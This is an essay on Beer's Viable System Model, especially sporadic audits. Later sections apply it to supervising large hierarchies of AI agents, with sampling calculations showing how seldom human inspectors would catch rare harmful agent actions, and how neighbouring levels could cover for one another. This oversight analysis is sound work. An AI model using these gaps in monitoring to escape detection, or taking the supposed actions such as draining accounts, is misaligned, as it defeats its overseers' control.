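# Sporadic Audits and Alarm Channels in Stafford Beer's Viable System Model, and Their Use in Overseeing AI Agents

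## What is the Viable System Model, and how free are its operating units?

The Viable System Model describes what an organization needs to maintain an independent existence in a changing environment. Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British management consultant, developed it over some thirty years within cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals, machines and organizations. In the model, an organization consists of operating units that largely run themselves and a few central functions that keep the units from disrupting one another, allocate resources, look ahead and set the organization's purpose. The people in those central functions work mainly from summaries, so Beer gave them two further channels, an occasional direct inspection of operations and an alarm that reaches the top without passing through the usual reports. Both channels are relevant to a newer kind of organization,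 the hierarchy of AI agents that assign tasks to one another and are too numerous for any human to monitor fully.

In his retrospective paper *The Viable System Model* (1989), Beer traced the first idea for the model to 1947–48, when he ran an army unit of 180 illiterate soldiers and wondered why a description of the individuals seemed to fit the unit as well. He took the question into the steel industry, where he worked as a production controller and did operational research, which applies scientific methods to management problems. His first version used set theory, and by his own account hardly anyone would study it. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972) he recast the model in terms of the human nervous system, and some readers dismissed it as an analogy. He answered with *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), where he built the same structure from first principles, and then with a workbook, *Diagnosing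 the System for Organizations* (1985), for readers who wanted to map their own organizations. The model's largest application was in Chile between 1971 and 1973.

### Variety, and the limits of central direction

Beer measured complexity by variety, a term he took from the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A system's variety is the number of its states that an observer can tell apart. In *The Viable System Model*, an introductory presentation, Hilder (1995) assigns a light switch a variety of two, a single-digit display ten, and a display of n digits 10ⁿ. The count depends on the observer, so the variety of a dimmer switch is the number of brightness levels the person in the room can tell apart.

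Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller can reduce the variety of results only by varying its responses. Suppose that twelve different things can go wrong at a furnace, and that under any one response each of them leads to a different result. A foreman who always responds the same way can get any of twelve results. With two well-chosen responses he can reduce that number to six at best, and with four to three. To get the same good result every time, he needs twelve responses. In general, the number of results cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

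A head office in the foreman's place might oversee six departments, each of which can be in ten distinguishable conditions. Together the departments have a million possible combinations of conditions. If the office has a hundred different instructions to choose from, there are still at least ten thousand possible results that it can't choose between. More staff would help a little, but each added department multiplies the number of combinations by ten, and offices don't add staff that fast.

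Most of the differences counted in this arithmetic do not matter. In *The Elemental Organisational Unit*, a taped talk from *The Falcondale Collection*, Beer pointed out that a manager has no reason to record the colour of a machine operator's eyes, although he added that eyes become important once somebody starts using an oxyacetylene torch. Leaving out such details is attenuation, which reduces variety before it reaches someone who could not cope with all of it. Amplification does the opposite, extending the effect of the few things that a manager can say or do. Advertising is an amplifier. Market research is an attenuator, although most people take it for an amplifier, since a firm uses it to narrow a whole population down to the likely buyers. The rule that everyone drives on the left does both, because one short statement gives the traffic police enormous regulatory power and takes many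 options away from drivers.

Beer thought management was almost entirely a matter of placing attenuators and amplifiers well. The environment has more variety than the operation, and the operation has more than its management, so attenuators must reduce variety on the way up and amplifiers must increase it on the way down. He extended Ashby's requirement to the channels that carry messages and to transducers, his term for the points where a message crosses a boundary and has to be translated. For example, a lecturer who speaks only Chinese can't teach an English audience, however much the lecturer knows or however long the lecture is.

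Some readers objected that the law is a tautology. Beer replied that all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong, and asked why managers constantly act as if this tautology were false. A stronger objection may be that nobody counts the states of a real firm. Beer did not claim to, and worked instead with obvious inequalities, such as a planning office of three men and a wallboard trying to schedule an entire steelworks. That may be enough for diagnosis, but the equations he built on the law, discussed below, relate quantities that no one has measured.

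### The five systems in a steelworks

System One, the first of Beer's five systems, consists of the operating units, which do what the organization exists to do. In a steelworks these are the blast furnaces, the melting shop and the rolling mills, each with its own manager, process, suppliers and customers. The accounts office is not an operating unit, however large it grows, because keeping accounts is not the purpose of a steelworks.

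An organization needs more than its operating units, as Beer illustrated in a talk also titled *The Viable System Model* with a quarrel between departments. The manager of a steel mill wants ten tonnes of steel an hour, constantly, to keep his machines moving. The department that supplies him has other customers and tells him he will get the whole lot on Friday afternoon. The people he supplies want their deliveries on particular days. Each manager is doing his job properly, but because each department's output feeds another, each one's adjustment upsets the next, and the swings grow.

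Coordination (System Two) damps those swings. In the steelworks it is production control, a job Beer held at twenty-three. Veteran managers from Yorkshire and Lincolnshire were not going to take orders from a young intellectual, but they could see that somebody had to sort out the muddle, so they accepted a schedule from him as a service. A school timetable is the purest example. Without it, five hundred children would arrive at the same room, and Beer had never met a teacher who felt victimized by it. Coordination covers only the work of stopping units from throwing one another off balance, without giving them orders, and Beer complained that people who used his model often mistook it for office work in general.

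Even with a schedule in place, no unit's manager knows what is happening in all the others. Operational management (System Three) sees all the units together and allocates resources among them. It typically uses optimizing techniques such as linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of activities under fixed limits. According to Beer, it may close a profitable department because the same money would earn more elsewhere in the works. The department's own manager could hardly reach that conclusion, both because of self-interest and because she does not see the alternatives.

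All of this concerns what Beer called the "inside and now". Intelligence (System Four) studies the outside world and the future. Its work includes market research, research and development, and the whole firm's relations with its customers. Beer insisted that the departments do not cover this ground between them, because each watches its own market. His example was an insurance company with businesses in Canada, the United States, England and Hong Kong. The Canadian manager may well consider an extra office in Saskatchewan, but none of the four managers has any reason to ask whether the company should open in Borneo. Similarly, a rolling-mill manager will know every buyer of steel strip but may not consider whether buyers will go on using steel.

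Policy (System Five) decides the identity and purpose of the whole system. It also balances operational management, which is concerned with running the present business, against intelligence, which is concerned with what may replace it. Its characteristic question is "What business are we in?", and Beer thought it profoundly difficult to decide who should count as "we", since shareholders, employees, customers and tax officials would each answer differently. He accepted that dividing up the subject another way might have produced a different number of systems, but he considered the fifth essential. Without something that closes the system and gives it an identity, no one can say which changes it has survived and which have turned it into something else.

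These systems are functions, and they don't correspond one to one with the boxes of an organization chart. In *Diagnosing the System for Organizations*, Beer (1985) warned that senior managers all have dealings in Systems Three, Four and Five. A single concern can also involve all the systems. When his seminar group discussed where safety belonged, they placed it nearly everywhere. Some of it is law, which is not negotiable, and some is inspection. A good deal is coordination, because one department must not send someone without a hard hat into another where rocks are falling. The general attitude to safety comes from the ethos at the top.

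### Recursion and the six vertical channels

Each operating unit is itself a viable system. The melting shop has its own crews, an internal schedule, a manager with an overall view, somebody who thinks about next year's furnaces and some idea of what the shop is for. The steelworks is likewise one operating unit of a steel company. Beer stated as a theorem that any viable system in a recursive organization contains viable systems and is itself contained in one. Each layer is called a recursion level and has the same five functions. At the level of the steelworks, the melting shop's Systems Three, Four and Five together count as the shop's management.

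The workbook applies this to a corporation with six divisions, each containing six companies. The analyst draws one chart for the corporation, six for the divisions and thirty-six for the companies. While he works on the corporation's chart, he treats the divisions as black boxes. Anything he writes inside them must concern how the corporation manages a division, not how the division manages itself. Beer recommended also looking one level up and one level down, but no further.

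It is less clear where the nesting ends. In the hotel talks, Beer followed an army down to the platoon and its sections, and said that the nesting always ends in people and that "you don't have organisations of computers". In his 1989 paper, he allowed that the theory may deal with entirely inanimate systems, such as computer-based communication networks. In *The Viable System Model as a Framework for Understanding Organizations*, Raúl Espejo, who had worked with Beer in Chile, and Gill usually stop at a small team with a complete task. They seem to do so for a practical reason, since below the team the analyst is no longer describing cooperation.

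On Beer's diagrams each unit's dealings with its own process and surroundings run horizontally, and whatever ties the units to one another and to the centre runs vertically. He counted six vertical channels:

1. The environment itself, where the units' markets overlap. People in one department hear from a customer about another.
2. The direct links between operations, which Beer drew as a squiggly line: half-finished steel passing from shop to mill, and also the gossip.
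3. Coordination, with its schedules and shared standards.
4. The resource bargain, a two-way negotiation between operational management and each unit's manager.
5. Command, which runs one way, downwards, and carries legal requirements and decisions already taken higher up.
6. The sporadic audit (System Three Star), in which operational management has someone examine the operations themselves.

In *Walking the Line*, Beer's collaborator Allenna Leonard counts seven because she includes the alarm channel. Beer once told the seminar that there were six but could find only five on the board. A day later he realized he had left out coordination.

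Under Beer's First Axiom of Management, the variety that all the operating units generate horizontally equals the variety that the six vertical channels together deploy. Each department could deal with its own furnace and customers in a great many ways, and the six channels must absorb that variety if the works is to stay one works. The channels can therefore substitute for one another. If a works manager abolishes production control, clashes over delivery times will still have to be handled through orders from above or arguments on the shop floor. Similarly, a manager who wants to give fewer orders must first strengthen the other five channels.

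Beer's account of what happens when this equation fails to hold is a little slippery. Under his First Principle of Organization, varieties in an institution tend to equate anyway, and designers should make sure they do so with the least damage to people and to cost. Even a badly run steelworks therefore balances, through stockpiles, arguments, customers who give up, and managers who do not know what is going on. Hilder quotes Beer's remark that the lethal attenuator of variety is sheer ignorance. This makes the axiom hard to refute, because an observer who finds too little variety in the channels can always say that ignorance made up the difference. The axiom works better as a prompt for designers to ask what is absorbing the rest of the variety when a channel carries so little.

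### Autonomy under policy

Over forty years, Beer had watched large firms alternate between centralizing and decentralizing. One set of consultants would find a company over-centralized and tell it to decentralize, then the next would find it fragmented and recommend joint purchasing, and the company would centralize again. He thought both sides were arguing about a quantity they had not defined. In his model autonomy is relative, and he wrote in the 1989 paper that it "does not mean zero interference".

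The ordinary limit on a unit is the resource bargain. The manager of the melting shop agrees to do some of the things the shop could do and leave the rest, and in exchange she gets a share of the capital, people and plant. She might promise a certain tonnage of two grades of steel and give up the idea of a third in return for a new furnace. She still decides how to organize the shifts. The second half of the bargain is accountability, since she has to show what she did with the resources. Hilder treats both halves as powerful attenuators, because the bargain rules out most of what the unit could have done and the need to account for the remainder restrains it further.

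Mandatory rules come down the command channel. Beer's clearest example is the railway signal. A timetable is a service that drivers can work around with a little goodwill, but stopping at a red signal is not negotiable, because a driver who runs through it may hit another train. The rules also include tax law, safety law and company-wide policy. Leonard argues that most management decisions should go through the bargaining channel, and that operational management needs to make clear which of the two it is using. A manager who mistakes an opening offer for an order loses freedom that nobody meant to take away. Espejo and Gill likewise reserve direct instructions for exceptional cases.

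Beer told the seminar that, under his law of cohesion, the centre restricts the operating units' variety only as far as required to maintain the identity of the system. Intervention up to that point is legitimate, and anything beyond it is "just interference". The law also rules out restricting variety too little. When one firm buys another, the buyer usually promises, often sincerely, to respect the new subsidiary's independence. Beer called this promise poppycock, because the links between the two levels inevitably take up some of the subsidiary's variety. A buyer that left all of it untouched would risk being taken over by the subsidiary.

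*The Heart of Enterprise* gives a more formal version, in which the variety in the operating units that operational management can access equals the variety that those units' own managing functions deploy. It is not obvious how this equation connects to the spoken version, which is a rule for bosses. At least on a natural reading, though, the equation brings out something the rule leaves unsaid, which is that the centre deals with what happens in a unit through that unit's own management.

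Beer used breathing to explain when management should step in. Breathing normally regulates itself, and people listening to a talk would take in nothing if they had to remember to breathe. But if one of them sees a bus about to leave, she takes a deep breath and runs, completely overriding that self-regulation. Beer said top management may likewise override an operating unit's autonomy if it has a good reason and thinks it can handle the consequences. In his view, most trouble in industry came from managers who intervened in things they should have left alone, or who did not understand what their intervention would do.

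The example works well because the lungs have no information about the bus. Only the whole person can see that it is leaving and that she needs to be on it, so the reason to intervene exists at her level and no lower. This agrees with Beer's test for where any decision belongs. A decision should go to the most junior level at which people can take it satisfactorily, and the criterion is "Have they got the information?" It moves up only if they have not. The melting shop therefore decides its own shift pattern, while operational management chooses between a new furnace and a new mill, because no single department can compare the two.

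Beer knew that in practice decisions also move up for worse reasons. Some move up because a manager wants someone else to take the blame, and others, as a member of the seminar pointed out, because superiors will not let anyone else take the risk. Beer's criterion also has a weakness, because the information available at a level can change. A head office that keeps the order book to itself can truthfully say that the departments lack the information to set their own schedules, even though it could fix this by sharing the book. The criterion would work better if people applying it also asked whether the lower level could be given the information.

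Leonard watched a small version of illegitimate intervention in a training exercise. Participants ran a mock factory with two self-managed operations and people assigned to each of the supporting systems. All went smoothly until the factory faced a big order, a demand for higher quality, and a health inspector. The people playing policy at once moved down to operational management, taking those playing intelligence with them, and soon all of them were standing at the edge of the two operations. They ignored coordination and the sporadic audit, and nobody was left to do the higher jobs. The next morning the group repeated the exercise more slowly and managed it properly. One workshop proves little, but Beer had described the same collapse from his consulting. He attributed it to the fact that people in policy have usually come up from operational management, so when something goes wrong they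 dive into the kind of problem they understand.

Critics have doubted that units under such a regime are really free. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, collects their objections. John Adams, reviewing a 1973 lecture by Beer, called the model a computerized tyranny that fits a slave and his master as well as it fits a worker and his minister. Peter Checkland objected in 1980 that the supposedly autonomous units get only the freedom compatible with the cohesion of a system that someone has defined for them. Thomas replies that "freedom" in ordinary use depends on several separate things, that Beer's writings take account of them, and that the critics overlook this.

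Checkland's description seems accurate, and Beer would probably not have denied it. In *The Heart of Enterprise* he wrote that freedom is in principle a computable function of a system's purpose "as perceived", so a unit's freedom depends on how someone perceives that purpose. The law of cohesion gives a unit manager some defence against the centre, since she can ask what an instruction has to do with the identity of the works. But that defence depends on how policy defines the identity. She has wide discretion if policy defines the works as a maker of sound steel, but every instruction passes her test if policy defines it as a place where everyone does things the chairman's way. The breathing example hides this problem because lungs have no views about what the body is trying to do. Beer admitted that a liver cannot resign, and answered that people in an oppressive organization can. His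 law assumes that the question of who ought to set the policy is already settled.

### What the reports leave out

A centre that keeps to these rules knows rather little about its units by design, because it leaves decisions to the people who have the information. Attenuators at every recursion level filter what reaches the centre, which would otherwise receive more than it could handle. In the limiting case, which Beer took from Ashby and admired, the loops between an operation and its management carry no figures, only the message "I'm all right how about you?", which a manager who is hiding a failure also sends.

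She need not be hiding anything, either. Espejo and Gill observe that accountability reports tend to reflect personal bias and the ordinary difficulties of communication, so operational management needs to check them against another source. Asking for more detailed reports doesn't necessarily solve the problem, as Beer saw at a steel company. The firm realized that its salesmen knew a lot about their clients but sent in only orders, so it asked them to estimate each client's reliability and future business, and enlarged the sales force by a fifth to give them the time. Beer, then a trainee, spent a week on the road with Tom, widely regarded as the best of the salesmen. They saw the required number of clients in the morning and spent the afternoon on a beach, where Tom began to fill in the forms. When Beer asked how he knew the figures, Tom said he was making them up.

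The company had paid for more channel capacity, but the forms were transferred to punched cards that sat on shelves because nobody at the other end knew what to do with them. The salesmen soon found this out. Beer classed it as a failure of the transducer. Even after he got the system working, the salesmen still believed that no one acted on their reports, so they kept sending rubbish, and nobody above them knew it was rubbish. A longer form would only have given Tom more boxes to fill. Beer exposed the figures because he happened to be on the beach with him. His model includes such visits by design, as sporadic audits, and has an alarm channel for trouble that cannot wait for a visit.

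## What does the sporadic audit inspect, and for whom?

Beer's week with Tom was close to a sporadic audit. He went where the salesmen were supposed to be working, could look at anything, and saw something the forms had no box for. But nobody in operational management had sent him, and nobody was waiting for his findings.

In the 1985 workbook, Beer described the Three Star channel as a sporadic, high-variety intervention in actual operations, and gave audit as a typical case. "High variety" means that the inspector can notice any of the many conditions a department might be in, whereas a monthly return can record only the few it has columns for. Beer thought his model had no single correct interpretation but did have wrong ones, and he expected most of those to concern coordination and the sporadic audit. The audit is easy to misinterpret because organizations carry out so many other inspections.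 A melting shop that tests every batch of its own steel, for example, is regulating itself. The test becomes part of a sporadic audit only if operational management sends someone to the shop to see what is going on.

### The nerve that became an audit

The audit function predates its name. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer modelled the company on the human body, in which most internal organs have two nerve supplies. The sympathetic nerves connect through a chain of junctions beside the spine and help the whole body respond in a balanced way. The parasympathetic nerves mostly start higher up, in the brain stem, and one of them, the vagus, runs down to the heart, lungs and stomach. The two supplies largely work against each other. For example, the heart beats faster when pressure rises in the veins that return blood to it, and slower when pressure rises in the arch of the aorta, with a different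 control centre handling each response.

Beer modeled coordination on the sympathetic chain, and the parasympathetic nerves were his model for a direct line between operational management and the operations. If the board calls for a burst of extra production, the departments adjust their plans to one another and drive each other on. Through the direct line, operational management can detect signs of strain, such as dangerous levels of overtime or inspection procedures made unreliable by haste, and then slow things down. Later in the book, Beer called this line "a kind of internal audit", which need not be financial or take place in an office.

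This account probably dates in substance from 1972, since Beer said he had added to the text for the 1981 second edition without altering it. The name Three Star was in use by the time of the 1985 workbook. An online guide, *Viable System Model*, still equates the parasympathetic system with the monitoring channel. The comparison is loose, because the vagus works all the time and slows the heart as well as carrying information about it. The physiology supports having a second path to the same organ, but it gives no reason to use that path only occasionally.

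### Following one audit

The annealing department of a steelworks heats steel and cools it slowly to make it softer. In Beer's scheme, routine information about the department consists of ratios comparing what it achieves with what it could achieve. If the ratio for steel strip falls outside its usual statistical range one week, coordination passes the number straight to the departments that use the strip so that they can change their plans, and the annealing manager starts to look for the cause. Beer complained that in an ordinary firm those departments might hear only of "a bit of trouble in the annealing". The ratio is more informative, but it doesn't explain why output fell.

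Operational management can call an audit if it is not satisfied with the annealing manager's explanation. Beer told his seminar that operational management summons the audits, and that they might look into finances, the management of people or electric motors. Here it might send an engineer from the rolling mill, with the annealing manager's knowledge. In *Brain of the Firm*, the unit's own management supervises the direct line locally. John Beckford sets out Beer's later version in his doctoral thesis, *The Viable System Model: A More Adequate Tool for Practising Management?* (1993), and writes that audits take place with the operating unit's agreement. But the engineer's findings go to operational management, and the audit would be much less useful if the annealing manager could edit them first.

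On the furnace floor, the engineer compares the logs with the meters and talks to the crew. He may find that the furnaces are in good order but that the charge-hands, who lead the work gangs, are running them from private notebooks. Beer described this happening in departments that had installed a new production control system, where some charge-hands didn't trust the system and kept using their notebooks. A manager in such a department could honestly report how the new system was supposed to work while charge-hands ran the machines from their notebooks.

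Operational management can then respond in several ways. It can change the resource bargain, for instance by paying for training if the manager agrees to phase out the notebooks. If the official schedule was so bad that the charge-hands had to work around it, production control can fix the schedule. If the notebooks are leading people to overheat the furnaces, operational management can forbid them through the command channel. Or it can pass the findings to the manager and let her decide what to do. This last response seems to fit best with Beer's rule that decisions belong at the most junior level that has the information, because the manager now has it.

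The engineer should not give orders, though Beer's texts are not entirely clear about this. In *Brain of the Firm*, the direct line establishes its own modes of control inside the unit, and the workbook still calls the audit an intervention. But the model has a separate channel for commands, and if inspectors could issue them too, a manager would have trouble telling an observation from an instruction.

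The department needs to hear something back from the audit. In the workbook, the line for the sporadic audit stands for a loop, like the other lines on the charts. If nothing ever comes of an audit, the people in the department will learn what the salesmen learned from the shelves of punched cards, and will give the next inspector worse answers.

### A rule, a practice and a check

The hard hat example from Beer's seminar shows how the audit differs from command and coordination. Command sets the rule that people must wear a hard hat under falling rock. Coordination establishes a common practice across departments, so that a worker from a department with no falling rock has a hat before someone sends him to one where rock falls. In the audit, someone walks through the works on an ordinary morning and checks whether people are wearing their hats.

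Suppose the inspector sees a man without a hard hat. If he has one in his locker and didn't bother to fetch it, operational management needs to enforce the rule. If his department never gave him one, stricter enforcement will mostly punish him for a gap between two departments, and the remedy is better coordination. A monthly accident count would not distinguish these cases, and would probably show neither, since he hasn't had an accident yet.

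Organizations often confuse these functions in practice. Beckford, a former internal consultant at a large financial institution, saw a salary policy become a command. Such a policy is meant to keep departments from upsetting one another over pay, but promising staff who had just been promoted learned that they could not expect another promotion for several years, however well they performed, because they were too young for their grade. Similarly, if inspectors always audit with the same checklist, departments will start to treat it as a set of orders.

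### Why the visits are irregular and go past the manager

Beer argued against regular audits with an example from the Second World War, which Beckford quotes. Prisoners of war in Germany escaped by digging tunnels between patrols. The patrols were rigorous, but the prisoners knew when to expect them. More patrols at fixed hours would have left less time for digging, but the prisoners would still have known when it was safe to start. In this example, unpredictable timing matters more than infrequent inspection.

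Another reason to keep audits infrequent is that an inspector can bring back far more detail than operational management can absorb, since Ashby's law applies to operational management as much as to any other controller. If inspectors examined every department all the time, somebody would have to summarize their findings in more totals and averages. Beer wanted audits because totals and averages may filter out what management most needs to know. The number of visits needed is partly a matter of sampling.

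The audit bypasses a department's manager less out of suspicion than because the department's routine controls and managers can miss things that matter. Beer pointed out that these controls compare events with a model of standard behaviour and respond to the differences, so they can't represent anything the model never allowed for, even when everyone is honest. Managers also don't know everything that matters to the rest of the organization. The audit was supposed to be free of the standard model and to serve the whole organization.

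Beer learned this early from an order for a single sheet of metal. The customer wanted a sheet slightly longer and wider than the works could make, and the sales manager told him it was impossible. The works manager was furious when he found out, insisted on taking the order, and tried at least a dozen times to make the sheet. After long delays and many complaints, senior management got involved, asked new questions, and found out that the customer was going to cut the sheet into tiny squares and stamp ashtrays out of them. So somebody filled the boot of a car with offcuts and drove them over.

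This inquiry began with complaints, so it was not a sporadic audit, but sporadic audits are meant to find facts like the one about the ashtrays. The dimensions on the order were correct, and so was the sales manager's account of what the works could do. More accurate reports on either would not have helped, because nobody had asked what the sheet was for.

### When the inspector stays

Beer was also warning managers who distrust their reports. In a passage that Beckford quotes, he criticized poor managements for watching what their units do "with all the zeal of an Inquisition". He offered audits as a way to learn about operations without centralizing power, an advantage that is lost if the audit never ends.

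Beer's test for where decisions belong helps explain why. A permanent inspector gives head office much of the information that the manager has, which weakens the case for leaving decisions with her. Even if head office doesn't intend to take them over, the manager may find it safer to ask the inspector before she changes a shift, and may eventually come to consult him on every decision.

Beckford gives an example of interference from head office, although it concerns the resource bargain and not an audit. A junior analyst uses a simple model of a unit's workload to dictate how many staff its manager may have and at what grades. The manager may know of local circumstances that make the result wrong, but the analyst ignores any that do not fit easily into the model. Beckford remarks that even relatively junior experts from head office expect people in the branches to treat them as "little tin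 gods". An inspector with the same attitude could do a lot of damage in a short visit, and more if stationed there permanently.

The usual reply is that unit managers should agree to audits beforehand. Audits can still be a surprise if the manager agrees to the arrangement but not to each date. Knowing the dates would let her prepare, just as an agreed patrol timetable would have helped the prisoners. As part of the resource bargain, she and operational management could settle what inspectors may examine, how long they may stay and who will see the results. Operational management would then choose the day. Because she would know that visits were coming at some point, she would have less reason to take one as an accusation.

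A manager's agreement to an audit may not mean much, however. Beckford notes that a resource bargain still counts as a bargain in the model even if one side dictates it, although he thinks this may threaten the organization in the longer run. A manager who can't refuse the terms of her budget probably can't refuse the terms of an audit either.

### Whom the auditor works for

When Beer drew the sporadic audit for his seminar, he said it got its authority from operational management, which also runs the units' budgets. Suppose the engineer finds that the annealing furnaces keep failing because operational management cut the maintenance budget last year. He has to report this to the people who made the cut, and they decide what happens to his report.

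To avoid this situation, professional standards for internal auditors call for the head of internal audit to answer to the board, usually through an audit committee, even if an executive handles day-to-day administration. This makes it harder for an executive to suppress a finding or remove the person who made it. In Beer's terms, such an auditor would work for policy. Beer's own auditor works for operational management, so closely that people often treat the two as one system. *Viable System Model* accepts treating them as either one system or two. Merging them at least makes it obvious that the auditor is not independent.

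The people who set policy may also learn little from the audits. In Beer's description, the part of operational management that receives the findings reports upwards on how well it is keeping the organization in balance, and he expected individual events to get lost in those reports. He also thought operational management was naturally inattentive in the upward direction because it has to protect the people above it from too much detail. He wrote that this can leave presidents and managing directors cocooned in ignorance. A finding about one furnace could therefore disappear without anyone trying to hide it. Beer's remedy was the alarm channel, which picks up such events on their way up, and he did not propose a separate auditor for policy.

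This arrangement makes more sense if the audit is mainly a way to run the works better. An engineer from the next department knows how a furnace should run, and his employer can fix a problem right away. An auditor from the board is likely to know less about furnaces and has to persuade someone else to act. The arrangement is much weaker when operational management itself is likely to be at fault.

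Recursion partly solves this problem. The steelworks is an operating unit of a larger company, so the company's operational management can audit the works and may discover what the budget cut did to the furnaces. But the same problem recurs one level up, and at the top nobody inside the organization can send an inspector. An outside body can. Espejo worked with one in Colombia, the National Audit Office, on a project that trained hundreds of auditors and proposed structural changes to both the office and the state enterprises. The auditors' reports were debated extensively in government and beyond. A national audit office does not get its authority from the managers of the enterprises it examines, so it has an independence that Beer's internal auditor lacks.

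### One level down

Beer's instruction to treat a corporation's divisions as black boxes was about drawing charts. He did not state it there as a limit on auditors, but it seems to imply one. If the corporation deals with its divisions and the divisions deal with their companies, then the corporation's auditors inspect the divisions' operations, and the divisions inspect the companies' operations. This matters most in deep chains, such as a hierarchy of AI agents that assign tasks to other agents.

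Beer's example had six divisions and thirty-six companies. Adding six departments to each company and six crews to each department gives five levels, with 216 departments and 1,296 crews. Suppose someone in a crew falsifies a test certificate. The department's auditors can catch this directly, because they inspect crews. The company's auditors inspect departments, the division's auditors inspect companies, and the corporation's auditors inspect divisions. The corporation therefore inspects only six of the 1,554 units below it, and learns about the rest from people who have already decided what to pass on.

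A calculation in *Brain of the Firm* gives some idea of how much information can get lost. Beer imagined a manager who has ten colleagues, can see two of them at a time, and spends ten minutes of every hour explaining what he has been doing. Each pair hears two minutes about an hour's work, a reduction of thirty to one. Beer applied this ratio to colleagues, but if it also held at every step up the chain, an hour of the crew's work would shrink to two minutes for the department's management, four seconds for the company's, and about an eighth of a second for the division's. A good summary loses less of what matters, because most of the hour was not worth reporting. But the head of the department chooses what goes into the summary, and he might leave out a false certificate.

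The corporation could instead send an auditor directly to the crew. This would be most useful where two neighbouring levels are covering for each other, since an ordinary audit assumes that each level wants to know what is happening in the one below. It would also avoid several rounds of translation. Beckford emphasizes that each part of an organization has its own language, and that some information is lost whenever a message passes from one part to another. But an accountant from the corporation may not understand what he sees at a furnace. And if every higher level could inspect the crew, the crew might have to deal with four sets of auditors instead of one, while the managers in between found their superiors bypassing them.

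An audit that skips levels seems easier to defend if it is used occasionally to test the audits at those levels. The workbook allows an analyst to chart only a difficult or typical division when charting them all is unnecessary. Similarly, a corporation auditing a division could trace a few certificates down to the crews that signed them and check whether the division and its companies had noticed anything wrong. If they had missed a false certificate, the corporation could raise this with the division, which would still be responsible for correcting its companies.

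## How much can occasional inspections find or deter?

Beer calls the audit sporadic in the checklist of his 1985 workbook but gives no rate. Under his First Axiom, the audit has to absorb the variety that the other five vertical channels leave over. Nobody has measured that remainder, so a works manager can't use the axiom to decide how many visits to make. The manager can calculate a number from sampling theory by specifying what the inspectors are looking for and roughly how rare it is.

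### The chance of reading a bad action

Suppose that a fraction p of all actions are bad and that an inspector picks n actions at random. The first one is fine with probability 1 − p. All n are fine with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the inspector reads at least one bad action with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

This treats each pick as independent of the others, which is accurate enough while the sample is a small part of the whole.

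If each of the 10,000 AI agents in a hierarchy takes 100 consequential actions a day, such as making a payment or changing a shared program, together they take a million. Ten human inspectors who each read 60 actions a day, at about eight minutes per action, would cover 600, or 0.06% of the total.

| Share of actions that are bad | Bad actions per day | Chance that a day's sample contains one | Days until that chance reaches 95% |
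|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 45% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 6% | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.6% | 500 |

In every row, the agents have taken about 5,000 bad actions by the time the inspectors have a 95% chance of having read one. This is because the inspectors have a 0.06% chance of reading any given action, so their chance of catching a bad one depends only on the total number of bad actions. If the bad actions are rude emails to suppliers, that is soon enough. But if the only bad action empties the company's bank account, the inspectors have about a one in 1,700 chance of reading it, and the money will be gone before they do.

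More inspectors would help, but to have a 95% chance of reading at least one of ten bad actions on the day they happen, they would need to read about 26% of the million actions. At 60 actions each, that would take about 4,300 inspectors.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the true rate of bad actions when a sample contains none. After n clean readings, management can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which (1 − p)^n is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After one clean day with 600 readings, the limit is 0.5%, which still allows almost 5,000 bad actions that day. A report of no faults therefore means little unless it includes the number of actions read.

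All of this assumes that an inspector recognizes every bad action she reads. If she recognizes only half of them, p is effectively halved, and the 45% in the first row of the table falls to 26%. Some bad actions are much harder to recognize than that, such as a false test certificate, which may look exactly like a true one.

### Faults that are still there next month

Inspectors are more likely to find faults that persist. Suppose that 1% of the agents have a persistent fault that any close examination will reveal. Inspecting 300 agents at random will find at least one faulty agent with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If a close examination means reading an agent's full day of 100 actions, the ten inspectors can examine six agents a day, so 300 will take them fifty days. That is slow, but a persistent fault will still be there on the fiftieth day, whereas emptying the bank account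 takes only a moment.

Reading scattered actions is more likely to turn up a bad one, but reading whole agents makes a pattern of faults easier to see. Suppose the faulty 1% of agents go wrong in one action out of ten, so that one action in 1,000 is bad overall. Scattered readings then include a bad action on 45% of days, while six whole agents include a faulty one on only 6% of days. But an inspector who reads a faulty agent sees about ten bad actions together and can work out what they have in common. If she sees only one bad action and knows nothing else about the agent, she may well put it down to bad luck. Reading whole agents seems closer to the high-variety inspection that Beer wanted, since one action out of context gives her little more information than a line on a form.

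Neither method does much about the rare, grave act. The obvious remedy is to stop choosing at random.

### Inspecting where trouble is likely

In the earlier example of ten bad actions in a million, a simple rule such as "payments to new accounts" might pick out 10,000 of the day's actions, including five of the ten bad ones. If the inspectors use all 600 readings on these, their chance of finding at least one bad action rises from 0.6% to about 26%. However, they have no chance of finding the other five as long as they inspect only the actions the rule picks out.

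A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some idea of how much inspections can find and deter. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) describe working with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments, 481 of the 960 plants were in the treated group. Each of these could expect about three inspections a year, and the regulator could not choose which of them got the extra visits. Compliance hardly rose, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself.

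When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues built a model of this behaviour and estimated that inspections of the regulator's choosing cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from simulations, so it depends on how accurate the model is. They also found that the regulator knew rather little about how much each plant polluted, so it presumably seldom visited some very dirty plants.

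This cost is serious for Beer's purposes because he wanted audits to find what the standard model of an operation did not allow for. Inspectors who go only where the model predicts trouble will mostly confirm the model. They will also record faults only in the places they visit, which makes those places look worse and the others look better.

Keeping some visits random therefore makes sense. If the inspectors set aside 100 of their 600 readings for actions that the rule doesn't pick out, they have a 95% chance of noticing any fault that affects 3% of those actions, but still almost no chance of reading one of the five rare ones. Risk-weighting finds rare faults in suspicious places and a random reserve finds common faults anywhere, but both miss rare faults in places that nobody suspects.

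### When an inspection deters

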